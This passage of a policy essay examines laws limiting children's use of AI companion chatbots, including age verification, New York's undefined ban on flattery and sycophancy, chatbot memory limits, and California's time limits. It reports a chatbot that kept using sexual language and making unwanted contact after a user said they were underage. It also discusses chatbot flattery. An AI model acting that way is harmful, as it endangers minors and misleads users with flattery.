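Age checks also burden adults who have a right to read lawful material. In a study for the Phoenix Center (2025), an American think tank, the economist George Ford argued that people easily avoid these checks, so the laws burden adults' speech without doing enough to protect minors. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* dismissed this as a familiar argument about VPNs. The browsing data partly support Ford, since many adults did get around the blocks. But the data can't show that the laws fail to protect children, because the panel included none.

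In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law for pornography by six votes to three. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which allows some burden on speech if the law serves an important public interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The ruling strengthens the legal case for checking ages before erotic roleplay. It gives less support to a law that also restricts a chatbot's nonsexual opinions, compliments and claims of friendship. American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

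New York's law is especially open to this objection because it doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy", as The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) points out. If a homework tutor tells a student that her essay is excellent, that could be flattery or an honest assessment. Tech:NYC, an industry group, objected to the "vague language" and warned against cutting children off from tools that help them learn, according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). Supporters can reply that a narrow ban on explicit content would leave emotional design untouched, and that the state can write more detailed rules. That is a good reason to regulate emotional design, but companies still need to know what these terms mean before they face penalties.

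### Lost support

Some teenagers use companion chatbots to cope, and a restriction takes that away. One account in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, described the apps as a source of comfort and creativity that helped teenagers through difficult times. Do and colleagues cite research that found Character.AI's ban was highly distressing for some people who lost access.

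New York's limit on memory could also cause chatbots to miss signs of danger from earlier conversations. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has stopped eating, the law appears to prevent it from using that information when she asks for a diet on Tuesday. The limit does protect her privacy and make it harder for the chatbot to act like a friend who knows her. An exception that let a chatbot remember signs of danger, but not use them to build a relationship, would reduce the risk while keeping some of that protection.

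Many of the people who value this support do not oppose all restrictions. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* wanted sensible limits for younger people and a ban on sexual material, while others stressed that users need alternatives and time to adjust. Another user described a chatbot that kept using sexual language and making unwanted contact after the user said they were underage.

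California's approach is closer to what these users asked for than a ban, because it limits their hours but still lets them talk to the chatbot. But two hours a day is still a lot of time for a child to spend with a companion chatbot. Nobody has yet tested whether those limits prevent dependence, and a teenager who reaches the limit can open another app.
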